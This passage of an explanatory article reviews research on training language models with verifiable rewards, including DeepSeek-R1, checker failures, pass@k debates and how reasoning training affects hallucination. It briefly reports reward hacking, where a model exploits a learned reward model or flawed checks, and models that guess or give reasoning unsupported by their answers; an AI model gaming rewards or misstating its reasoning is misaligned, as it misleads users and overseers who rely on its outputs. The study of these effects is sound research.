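The first two authors, Pratuat Amatya and Vinay Setty, work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that may benefit if training alone can't make models accurate. They have released their code, data and trained models, so others can check the work. They also contacted all five papers' authors about differences between each paper and its released code. Only FAITH's authors had replied by publication. They supplied the missing data for the rectifier and confirmed that its Llama-3 configuration was lost.

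The re-run did not include FactTune, Binary RAR or TruthRL. Its findings on evidence and relevance bear most directly on FactTune and on Binary RAR's results for long answers, which also depend on automatic checks of claims. TruthRL's questions have reference answers, so the choice of search results can't change its scores in the same way. The choice of judge can still change them, as TruthRL's own test with a rule-based check showed.

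## Checking answers in mathematics and code: DeepSeek-R1

Much of the doubt about training on long factual answers comes from the claim checkers, which depend on what a search finds and how a language model interprets it. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer instead, by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. Training on checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

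The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. The models' developers credit earlier work that rewarded correct mathematics answers or used feedback from running code. They made the technique one stage in training a general assistant. They kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the verifiable reward worked better alone than with a reward model's score added.

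The best-known example of RLVR is *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek trained its precursor, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipping supervised fine-tuning because human solutions might have limited the kinds of reasoning the model tried.

### A mathematics problem

One of DeepSeek's test problems comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It calls a number "*b*-eautiful" if it has two digits in base *b* and those digits add up to its square root. For example, 81 in base 13 is written 63, and 6 + 3 = 9, the square root of 81. The problem asks for the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The answer is 211. If this were a training problem, R1-Zero would learn from it as follows.

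1. The model writes 16 solutions, each with its reasoning first and a final answer in a box.
2. A program extracts the contents of each box and ignores the reasoning.
3. The program compares each answer with 211 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

If four of the 16 solutions end in 211, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect on training.

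DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. This reward does not affect the comparison between solutions in a group once they all follow the format.

Each training step used 32 questions and produced 512 answers to check. Over 10,400 steps, that made about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as in a typical Binary RAR run. The drift penalty was weak, with a weight β of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the change since the last replacement.

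### A programming problem

Another test problem describes a stack of cards with a number on each. The program must take *K* cards from the bottom, put them on top in the same order, and print the result. With the cards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and *K* = 3, the right output is 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. In the problem's second example, the cards are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and *K* = 2, and the order doesn't change.

The sampling and the update work as before, but the checker runs the model's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, for both mathematics and code.

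The tests need to go beyond the examples in the problem. A faulty program that ignores *K* and always moves the top two cards to the bottom gives the right output on both examples. But with five cards and *K* = 1, it prints 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 instead of 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. DeepSeek therefore used hidden tests, which also check whether the program is fast enough.

The original tests weren't public for 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, then selected those that caught mistakes in incorrect ones. This makes the tests good at catching mistakes that people make, but a model may make different mistakes.

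DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data also included about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The 26,000 mathematics problems included no proofs, because proofs are hard to check automatically.

### R1-Zero's results

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's solutions also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward didn't depend on either.

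These gains depended on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics succeeded, so size wasn't the only factor.

AIME is no longer a demanding test for the best models, several of which have scored close to 100% on recent editions. These scores don't show how much verifiable rewards contributed, since a model's accuracy also depends on its size, its pretraining and how long it reasons about each problem.

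DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks mainly because of reward hacking. When it trained a language model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. A reward model also has to be retrained as training leads the language model to exploit its weaknesses, which takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests when training R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

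### What an exact check misses

Matching the final answer doesn't test the reasoning. In the AIME problem, the number of *b*-eautiful integers depends on how many different primes divide *b* − 1. With four primes there are 15. A solution that wrongly includes the number 1, written as "01", would get 16, which is still more than ten, so its final answer would still be 211. The reward would reinforce the miscount along with the rest of the solution. On a multiple-choice question with four to eight options, a random guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

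RLVR is limited as a way to improve accuracy more broadly because it rewards a correct final answer even if the explanation contains false statements, and readers may rely on the explanation too. DeepSeek considered scoring each step with a process reward model but decided against it because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge automatically, and the model can easily exploit a learned judge.

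The check can also reject a right answer. If the reference is 1/2, a program that compares text will reject 0.5, and if the reference is (*x* + 1)², it will reject *x*² + 2*x* + 1. DeepSeek's evaluations use SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to recognise such equivalents. A checker can also extract the wrong answer from a response. On GSM8K, Tulu 3's checker takes the last number, so it would read "She has 18 eggs, down from 21" as 21.

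When the check rejects a correct solution, GRPO discourages it as strongly as a wrong one. This does little harm if the model only learns to write fractions in the expected form, but more in programming, where a test may require something the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name.

OpenAI measured this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software issues and unit tests check the result. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the company audited 138 problems its models often failed to solve, and that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The rate would probably be lower in a random sample, since OpenAI chose problems its models often failed. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found faults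 in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. Both benchmarks are for evaluation, but DeepSeek's bug-fixing tasks also came from GitHub issues with unit tests, so training data of this kind could have similar faults.

Carefully built checks can be much more reliable. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, each made by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" gives a false statement, with 2 as the counterexample. Each statement has its own program that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and makes the conclusion false.

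One of the researchers checked 177 of these verdicts by hand and confirmed 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections. VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable in the re-run by Amatya and colleagues.

Even a reliable check can be used in a way that rewards wrong answers. One of the two rewards that Zouak and colleagues tested gives 1 point whenever the proposed counterexample breaks the conclusion, even if it violates the remaining conditions. In the example about primes, the number 4 would earn the point because it isn't odd, but it isn't a valid counterexample because it isn't prime. After training with this reward, 59% of the model's answers to test problems broke the conclusion, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. So about one in seven of the answers that would have earned the point were wrong.

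The other reward gave partial credit for each condition met. The model trained with it produced the same share of valid counterexamples, but it recognised 34% of true theorems when prompted in the style used in training, compared with 65% for the model trained with the simpler reward. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit. The reward also subtracted 0.3 when the model answered that no counterexample existed, which may have discouraged the right response to a true theorem.

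### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

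The following invented example with two problems shows how training can improve accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems the model can solve at all.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when *k* was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. They found that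 distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can add new ways of reasoning.

Pass@*k* counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's high score with many attempts may therefore overstate what it can work out. Lucky guesses are a less convincing explanation for high coding scores, because a random guess almost never passes the tests.

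DeepSeek's account is partly consistent with that of Yue and colleagues. Its researchers write that pretraining on a large amount of mathematics and code lets the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then select the best ones. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps, and it did much worse than a model of the same size that had learned from R1's solutions.

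These results are consistent with the gains in single-attempt accuracy, which matter most to someone who asks a question once. But they suggest that RLVR can raise that accuracy only up to the share of problems that the base model solves at least occasionally. GRPO also needs those occasional successes, because a group with no correct solution provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct solution.

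Single-attempt accuracy can rise even without a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on a 500-problem test from MATH rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when the reward depended on correct answers. Random rewards seemed to strengthen the model's existing and useful habit of reasoning by writing out computer code. They often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. So without a random-reward run for comparison, a gain on one Qwen model doesn't show that checking the answers caused the improvement.

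The check can still matter. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle experiments, models rewarded at random collapsed more often than models rewarded by a checker.

Part of a gain can also come from following the required format. Zouak and colleagues report these results for Qwen3-4B on 201 counterexample problems, using the simpler of their two rewards.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts | Answers the verifier could read |
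|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 49% | 42% |
| After SFT | 35% | 64% | 82% |
| After SFT and RLVR | 50% | 67% | 95% |

With eight attempts, the trained model solved many more problems than the starting model, but most of that gain came from SFT. RLVR added 15 points with one attempt and only three with eight, as one would expect if it mainly made the model more reliable rather than giving it new abilities. More than half of the starting model's answers were unreadable and failed before the verifier could test them. Among readable answers, 71% of the starting model's were valid, compared with 53% after RLVR. This doesn't mean that training made the model worse at mathematics, because the starting model may have given readable answers mostly to easier problems.

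Other researchers argue that, under the right conditions, RLVR can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this claim in its title. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2 trained with RLVR and with SFT alone, using problems known to be inside or outside the training data. They conclude that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but only makes correct answers easier to sample in larger ones. The benefits were smaller in code than in mathematics.

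In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They cite studies in which long training helped models solve unfamiliar synthetic tasks or find new strategies for extremely hard ones. In their account, a model tends to keep relying on what it learned first, which they call primacy bias, so RLVR improves performance on problems that suit this earlier learning and makes little progress on the rest.

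They first tested the idea on image classification, where they could control everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small network on images in which some classes were much more common than others, then trained it with GRPO and a reward of 1 for the right label. The common classes served as easy problems and the rare ones as hard problems.

When the second stage used mostly common classes or an equal mix, pass@*k* fell. When it used mostly rare classes, pass@*k* rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@*k* did not fall this way in networks that skipped pretraining and started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes and the fewer of its weights changed.

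Nguyen and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems brought only modest overall gains but most expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and long training on them could cause it to forget how to solve easy ones. This would explain why studies of familiar mathematics find a loss at large *k* while studies of unfamiliar tasks find a gain, since a model has less to forget on tasks it could barely do before.

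If this account is right, single-attempt accuracy can rise even on problems that the base model almost never solves, but this requires long training on hard problems. Accuracy on easier problems may fall at the same time, so an average over both could hide either change.

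## Factual errors in models trained on checkable answers

Training a model with a program that compares mathematics answers or runs code can change how the model handles factual questions, even though the program does not check birthdays, book titles or medical facts. Researchers have reported both gains and losses, depending mostly on what else the training included and how errors are counted.

### Comparisons of released models

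The issue drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One test in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* is PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives the hallucination rates (how often a model answered falsely) as 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

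OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It attributes o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. In an invented example, one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while another answers 95 and gets 60 right. The second model gives more correct answers, but it also gives 35 wrong answers, compared with 15 for the first. OpenAI adds that the effect appeared minor on SimpleQA. Since o1 is also a reasoning model, the comparison with it doesn't show how reasoning training affects a model that hasn't had any.

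The Meta researchers who designed the reward for precision, detail and relevance compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on long answers. The hallucination rate, the share of unsupported claims, was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) made similar comparisons on three other tests. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA measure how many of a model's answers are truthful. HaluEval-QA gives the model a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct. The table shows the share of truthful or correct answers, first for non-reasoning models and then for related reasoning models.

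| | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 59.1% → 51.1% | 70.6% → 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → version trained on R1's outputs | 26.4% → 8.8% | 12.2% → 4.6% | 36.7% → 14.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 53.1% → 56.0% | 62.6% → 70.2% |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning significantly increases hallucinations. However, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, a comparison they don't discuss. The Llama model in the second row was trained on R1's outputs by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its lower scores can't be a direct effect of reinforcement learning.

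The HaluEval-QA result may also reflect a measurement problem. The distilled Llama model scored only 14.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The model is unlikely to choose false answers that consistently. More probably, many of its responses were unfinished or in a format that the scoring didn't accept.

Li and Ng read 200 incorrect R1 responses to HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly. Most of the errors came from false steps in the reasoning. The next most common problem was sound reasoning followed by a final answer that didn't match it. In some cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one.

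None of these comparisons isolates the cause. R1 differs from V3 in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and later training on general requests.

### Training on mathematics alone

In a controlled experiment reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) compared four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters before and after training them with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But all the problems had solutions and only a correct answer earned a reward, so "I don't know" never earned one.

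Shi and colleagues then gave the models unanswerable word problems from a set called UMWP. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax".

To make models less likely to answer problems that lack enough information, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make some training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The board held the numbers 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the board could also have held the numbers 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered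 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, the same model answered "I don't know".

In the main experiment, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set, and the model earned the full reward for declining to answer them. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
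| Declined: unanswerable word problems (UMWP) | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Declined: unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Correct: GSM8K | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Correct: 2023 AMC competition | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The two larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems, but their accuracy on solvable ones fell by a few points. The smallest model hardly learned to decline until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. When that share was 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

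The models also declined factual questions, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested only factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The training labels were also imperfect. In a manual check of a sample, about 87% of o3-mini's rewritten problems were valid.

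*FARCA* provides better evidence about ordinary facts. Its runs use GRPO and start from two models with three billion parameters. One run trains only on 8,523 mathematics problems, and the other adds 2,000 factual questions. Both reward only the format and the final answer.

| | Before training | Mathematics only | Mathematics and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B: TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 30.4% | 18.1% | 42.6% |
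| Qwen2.5-3B: SimpleQA, F1 score | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K, correct | 66.0% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B: TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 22.9% | 14.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B: SimpleQA, F1 score | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: GSM8K, correct | 60.4% | 74.2% | 73.3% |

The mathematics training caused the loss here, since nothing else had changed. Adding factual questions more than reversed the loss and lowered GSM8K scores by only about a point. The 2,000 added questions can't have taught the models many of the facts in the tests, so the mathematics training probably hadn't erased much knowledge either. It seems to have changed how the models answered, and training on factual questions corrected that. Both models are small and can answer very few SimpleQA questions correctly, so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

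### Proposed mechanisms

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation of why rewarding only the final answer leads to hallucinations. It has three parts.

- **Noisy updates.** If the reward is 1 or 0, an attempt provides a learning signal only when it is correct, which happens with probability *p*. The variance of the signal, divided by the square of its average, is (1 − *p*)/*p*. This is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 99 when one in a hundred does, so training on hard problems is erratic.
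- **Exploration.** To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep producing varied outputs, and this randomness raises the risk of false statements.
- **Confident errors.** If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it never earns a reward on it. Training then has no signal that would move the model away from the error.

Li and Ng derive these effects but don't measure how much each contributes. Their argument about exploration assumes that the model keeps exploring and doesn't show that training makes it do so. Their argument about confident errors explains why an existing error would survive, but not why a new one would appear. All three effects also concern the questions used in training, while the losses in the mathematics-only runs appeared on other kinds of questions.

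The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that at least part of the problem has a simpler cause. Rewarding models only for correct answers encourages guessing, and the guessing carries over to questions outside mathematics.

### When reasoning training helps recall

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models recall facts better than their non-reasoning counterparts. They tested the models on short factual questions, without documents to consult, and grouped them by how their developers had trained them. The table gives the share of questions that the non-reasoning and reasoning versions answered correctly.

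| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| | DeepMath-Zero (7B) | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| SFT only, on R1's reasoning | Llama-8B version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
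| | Llama-70B version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models in the first group improved on both tests, including two from the GLM family that the table leaves out. Yao and colleagues think that long reasoning lets a model write out its stored knowledge before it gives an answer. Most models in the other groups lost accuracy.

The researchers identified two patterns in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, a model repeats the same false idea until it runs out of space. In think-answer mismatch, it gives an answer that its reasoning doesn't support. For example, one model's reasoning about who founded the Red Hot Peppers settled on Freddie Keppard, the reference answer, but the model then answered Fred Hager.

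Repetition and mismatch explain only part of the 20 points that DeepMath-Zero lost on TriviaQA. Repetition appeared in 14.7% of its wrong answers and mismatch in 4.3%. Even if all those answers would otherwise have been right, they would account for only about 12 of the points.

Yao and colleagues also asked each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Confidence became a better guide to correctness in a model that had both training stages, and a worse one in models that had only one. They report that a classifier reading the models' internal activations confirmed this. However, nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracy figures are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the paper.

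The study used released models, so the groups also differ in size and training data. R1's training covered general requests as well as mathematics and code, whereas the models trained by reinforcement learning alone were mostly trained on problems with checkable answers. The first group's advantage may therefore come from its broader data rather than from combining two training stages. This would fit the FARCA runs, which had no supervised stage but still improved once their training data included factual questions.

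Whether DeepSeek's R1 is more accurate than its V3 depends on the test. R1 answers more SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions correctly, but it does worse on Li and Ng's tests, and more of the claims in its long answers are unsupported. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from several studies that reasoning models hallucinate more on simple tasks that don't require reasoning, but R1's results on short questions are an exception.

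Counting correct and wrong answers separately resolves some of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. A model that reasons for longer and declines less often can get more questions right while also giving more wrong answers, as OpenAI says of o3. In long answers, a model that is more willing to make claims also makes more unsupported ones. That willingness can't explain R1's result on HaluEval-QA, where the model only has to choose between two answers.

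### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

If false reasoning steps cause many of the errors, one remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. KnowRL gives the whole chain of reasoning a single score. Three other methods, all based on GRPO, assign credit to parts of the chain, using a collection of documents for each training question.

Suppose a model has to name the country where Yo-Yo Ma was born. It writes three sentences of reasoning and correctly answers "France". The documents give his birth year as 1955. Assume the response scored above the group's average and has an advantage of 1. The table shows the advantage each method would give each sentence.

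| Sentence | Answer check only | FSPO | FaithRL | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951." | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.90 for "Paris", −0.46 for "1951" |
| "He studied at the Juilliard School." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "Paris is the capital of France." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

With an answer check alone, training reinforces the wrong year as strongly as everything else.

**FSPO**, Li and Ng's method, uses a small model to check each sentence of a response against the documents. A sentence scores 1 if the documents support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The response's reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the answer is correct, for a total of 1.33 in this example. FSPO then reverses the sign of a sentence's advantage if it is opposite to the sign of the sentence's score, so the two true sentences would have been reinforced even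 if the answer had been wrong. One weakness is that a response with a wrong answer and only supported sentences gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with neutral reasoning.

**FaithRL** (Gui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) checks whether each step relies only on the evidence needed for the answer. The sentence about Juilliard is true but irrelevant, so it earns no credit. When a response scores below average, FaithRL penalizes only the steps that fail this check.

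FaithRL also sets the reward for the final answer according to how the model performed before training. If the model initially gave a correct response to a share *x*₀ of questions and a false one to a share *y*₀, a correct response earns *y*₀, a false one −*x*₀ and an unnecessary refusal 0. On a question that the documents can answer, it is then worth answering when

$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

The starting Llama model answered 54.1% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, correctly and 32.8% incorrectly. This gives a threshold of 62% for how certain the model has to be, and the threshold is higher for a starting model that is more accurate.

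**FARCA**, from August 2026, splits sentences into single facts and links each one to the words that express it, so "Paris" and "1951" can receive different credit. A checker scores each fact from 0 to 1, and FARCA rescales the score to a value *r* between −1 and 1. It then removes the most relevant sentence from the documents and checks again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence, so FARCA gives it less weight. With Δ for the change in *r*, the weight and the new advantage are

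$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

In the example, the invented scores are 0.95 for "Paris" and 0.05 for "1951". Removing the sentence about his birth changes them to 0.35 and 0.25. The weights are then 0.99 and 0.77, which produce the advantages in the table. (The other two sentences have the same scores as "Paris".)

The same rule only weakly penalizes invented details that no document mentions. Removing evidence can't change the score of such a detail, so Δ is 0 and *w* is only 0.31. Even if *r* is −1, the detail keeps an advantage of 0.38 in a response with an advantage of 1, although it slightly lowers the response's overall reward.

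### Results of checking the steps

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. They report that FSPO beat plain GRPO on the same data.

Two other groups re-ran FSPO and found less benefit. In the FARCA experiments, it scored below plain GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on factual tests. Gui and colleagues found that FSPO gave fewer wrong answers than GRPO but also fewer correct ones with Llama, and more wrong answers and fewer correct ones with Qwen. Each group was testing FSPO as a rival to its own method, so neither result is fully independent.

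Gui and colleagues put the documents in the prompt, so they tested reading rather than recall. They made some questions unanswerable by removing a necessary document. The table shows averages over three question sets, and "correct" includes declining to answer an unanswerable question.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.3% / 30.4% | 67.8% / 16.2% |
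| GRPO, answer check only | 80.7% / 16.1% | 82.8% / 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% / 13.1% | 82.2% / 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% / 9.8% | 82.4% / 7.3% |

Even plain GRPO lowered the share of wrong answers here, because the training questions resembled the test questions and the model earned a reward for answering "I don't know" on some of them. FaithRL lowered it further, mostly through its reward for the final answer. On Qwen, that reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, and adding the step check brought them to 7.3%. The step check also changed the reasoning. The share of properly supported steps rose from 51% to 83% during FaithRL training, but barely improved under GRPO or TruthRL.

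FARCA's gains over plain GRPO on the same data were also small. Averaged over four factual tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.9 before training, 9.7 after training on mathematics alone, 23.2 with factual questions added and 25.4 with FARCA. Adding 2,000 factual questions therefore raised the average by 13.5 points, and checking the reasoning raised it by about two more. Without either the link to individual words or the reliability weights, the average was about 24.4.

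Checking the steps also matters for anyone who reads the reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions about news articles supplied in the prompt. The article supported 67% of the model's answers, but it supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of responses. They found that rewarding only the answer made the reasoning less faithful. Their method, also called FaithRL, cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare two continuations of the same beginning.

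### Deployed models, with and without search

OpenAI's August 2025 *GPT-5* system card treats gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The figures below for short questions come from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results. The figures for long answers come from OpenAI, and their hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong. LongFact has separate questions about concepts and about specific things, such as people and places.

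| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without search** | | | |
| SimpleQA: correct / wrong | 54% / 46% | 55% / 40% | 44% / 52% |
| LongFact, concepts: wrong claims | 5.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| LongFact, specific things: wrong claims | 7.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies: wrong claims | 24.2% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| **With search** | | | |
| LongFact, concepts: wrong claims | 4.5% | 0.7% | – |
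| LongFact, specific things: wrong claims | 5.1% | 0.8% | – |
| FActScore biographies: wrong claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | – |

OpenAI's models show the same pattern as DeepSeek's. o3, a reasoning model, answered more short questions correctly than GPT-4o, but a much larger share of the claims in its long answers were wrong.

Search removed most of o3's errors in biographies but only about a quarter to a third of its errors on LongFact. On all three tests of long answers, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 made with it, so better use of search can't explain the whole improvement. Some tasks are still hard without search. *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* (Human Progress, reprinted from *Nature*) describes an outside test in which GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o.

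On short questions, gpt-5-thinking's accuracy was almost the same as o3's, and the improvement came from declining about 5% of them. The change was larger in the smaller models. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If a correct answer scores 1 and a refusal 0, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04.

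These figures are for 2025 models and don't show how accurate later ones are. They also don't show what caused the difference. A reward like TruthRL's can produce fewer wrong answers with almost the same number of correct ones, but so could supervised examples of declining to answer or a change in the training data. Developers rarely disclose which training step caused a change in factual accuracy.

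## Does training on checkable tasks improve open-ended answers? A controlled comparison

Programs can't check the answers to most chatbot requests, so developers who train models on mathematics and code need some of the improvement to carry over to those requests. Comparing released models doesn't reveal how much carries over, because their developers usually changed the training questions and the reward together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed them one at a time. They found that training on mathematics raised a judge model's ratings of open-ended answers, but much less than training on chat requests did. They did not check whether the answers were true.

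### One recipe with different prompts and rewards

The main runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model fresh from pretraining. Each run uses PPO, 5,000 prompts, 15 passes through them and no drift penalty. The prompts come from three sources:

- **Math** prompts are competition problems from the MATH training set.
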